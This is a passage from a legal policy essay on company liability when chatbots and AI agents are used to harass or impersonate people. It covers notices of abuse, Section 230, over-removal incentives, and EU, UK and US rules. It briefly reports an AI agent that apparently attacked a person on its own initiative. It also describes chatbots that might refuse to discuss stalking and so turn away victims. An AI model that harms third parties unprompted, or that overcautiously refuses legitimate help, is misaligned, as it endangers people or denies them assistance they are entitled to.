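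A notice of abuse can give a company knowledge about one person, beyond a general awareness that abuse happens. A useful notice identifies the harasser's account, the target and the material he is sending out, as Doe's did. But a notice is only an accusation, and Daniel could send one about Maria. If the company investigates, confirms the abuse and keeps serving the harasser, it can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know it was being used for abuse. If it refuses to investigate, a court may find it negligent without deciding that it knew about the abuse.

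In Doe's case, the reply came from a support address and was signed only "Jomar". A company generally can't avoid responsibility for what an employee learned on the job by saying that another department didn't know. But a note read by a support worker is weaker evidence of deliberate help than a decision by senior management.

The legal value of a notice also depends on Section 230. Herrick complained to Grindr many times, but this didn't help his case because Section 230 immunity covered Grindr's response. If a court decides that OpenAI helped to create the reports about Doe, a single notice could have more legal value than all of Herrick's complaints did.

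### Liability and the fear of over-removal

The argument for liability begins with the company's ability to stop the harm easily. Maria can't delete a chatbot that impersonates her, and a protection order against Daniel doesn't bind the strangers the chatbot invites. The company can suspend the chatbot in seconds, but it earns nothing by helping Maria and, under a broad immunity, faces no damages for ignoring her. The possibility of damages would give it a reason to read her complaint. Scruff replied to Herrick and removed the fake accounts without being forced to, but a target's safety should not depend on which app the harasser picks.

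Critics of liability fear that companies would remove too much. Suppose that leaving a harasser's account open could cost a company $1 million in damages, while closing an account loses $240 a year in subscription fees. The company would save money by closing any account with more than about a one in 4,000 chance of leading to such a judgment. It would close the accounts of thousands of innocent people, and harassers would learn to get their targets banned by complaining about them.

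The same incentive would affect what chatbots refuse. A company that feared lawsuits over stalking could make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject at all. Judging by the forum that Tabassum and colleagues studied, most of the people turned away would be victims. The company might also read more private conversations to protect itself.

A negligence rule reduces this problem because it requires reasonable care, not a correct decision every time. A company that promptly investigated Daniel's complaint about Maria and sensibly rejected it should win in court. But even a successful defence could cost far more than $240, so some pressure to remove accounts would remain. The law could reduce that pressure further by protecting companies from liability for honest mistakes if they review each complaint within a fixed time, record their reasons and let the user appeal. A company that ignored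 a complaint would still be liable.

### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Digital Services Act already protects a company from liability for illegal content it stores for a user if the company doesn't know about the content, or acts quickly once it does. Anyone can send the company a notice, which counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and requires platforms to suspend people who often send clearly unfounded notices.

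Herrick's complaints would have had more force under these rules, but the rules do not settle who created a chatbot's answer, because the exemption covers information that a user provides. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all* discusses a German decision that held companies liable for their chatbots' errors. The decision suggests that European courts may treat the output as the company's own.

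The EU has also revised its rules on defective products to cover software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. The new directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage, and a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the harm. The man's own choices would therefore be less of an obstacle for someone in Doe's position, though she would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

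The United Kingdom relies more on a regulator. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, including harassment and stalking, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. They must also accept complaints from people who are the subject of the content but don't use the service, such as Maria. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the act gives targets no general right to sue for a breach of these duties, so Maria might receive nothing even if Ofcom fines the company.

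Ofcom said in November 2024 that the act covers chatbots that users create and make available to others, so it would cover a public persona like Florence's. It less clearly covers a private conversation like the one that produced the reports about Doe, because no other user takes part.

| | Can a target sue the company? | What does a notice change? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Often not over other people's content, possibly over what a model wrote | Little if Section 230 applies, potentially a lot if it doesn't |
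| European Union | Yes, under national law, if the host's exemption fails or a product is defective | It can give the host knowledge, after which it must act quickly |
| United Kingdom | Not under the Online Safety Act's safety duties, though other laws may apply | It can trigger a duty to remove illegal content, which Ofcom enforces |

### Proposals in the United States

American proposals on liability conflict. A White House framework recommends a single national standard and says that states should not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Applied broadly, that could defeat claims like Doe's, since her former boyfriend is such a third party. Her lawyers could answer that they are suing over OpenAI's own design choices and its own decision to restore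 the account. The institute says the framework leaves open where to draw the line between a duty about design and liability for other people's acts.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer. "Third parties" here means the people harmed, and the bill would help someone an AI agent attacked on its own initiative, as may have happened to Scott Shambaugh.

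How much it would help a harasser's target depends on what "unintended" means. If Daniel tells an agent to advertise Maria's table and answer the replies, the agent does what he intended, though not what its developer intended. A draft that covered only what the user didn't intend would protect Maria from a malfunctioning agent but not from one that obeyed Daniel.
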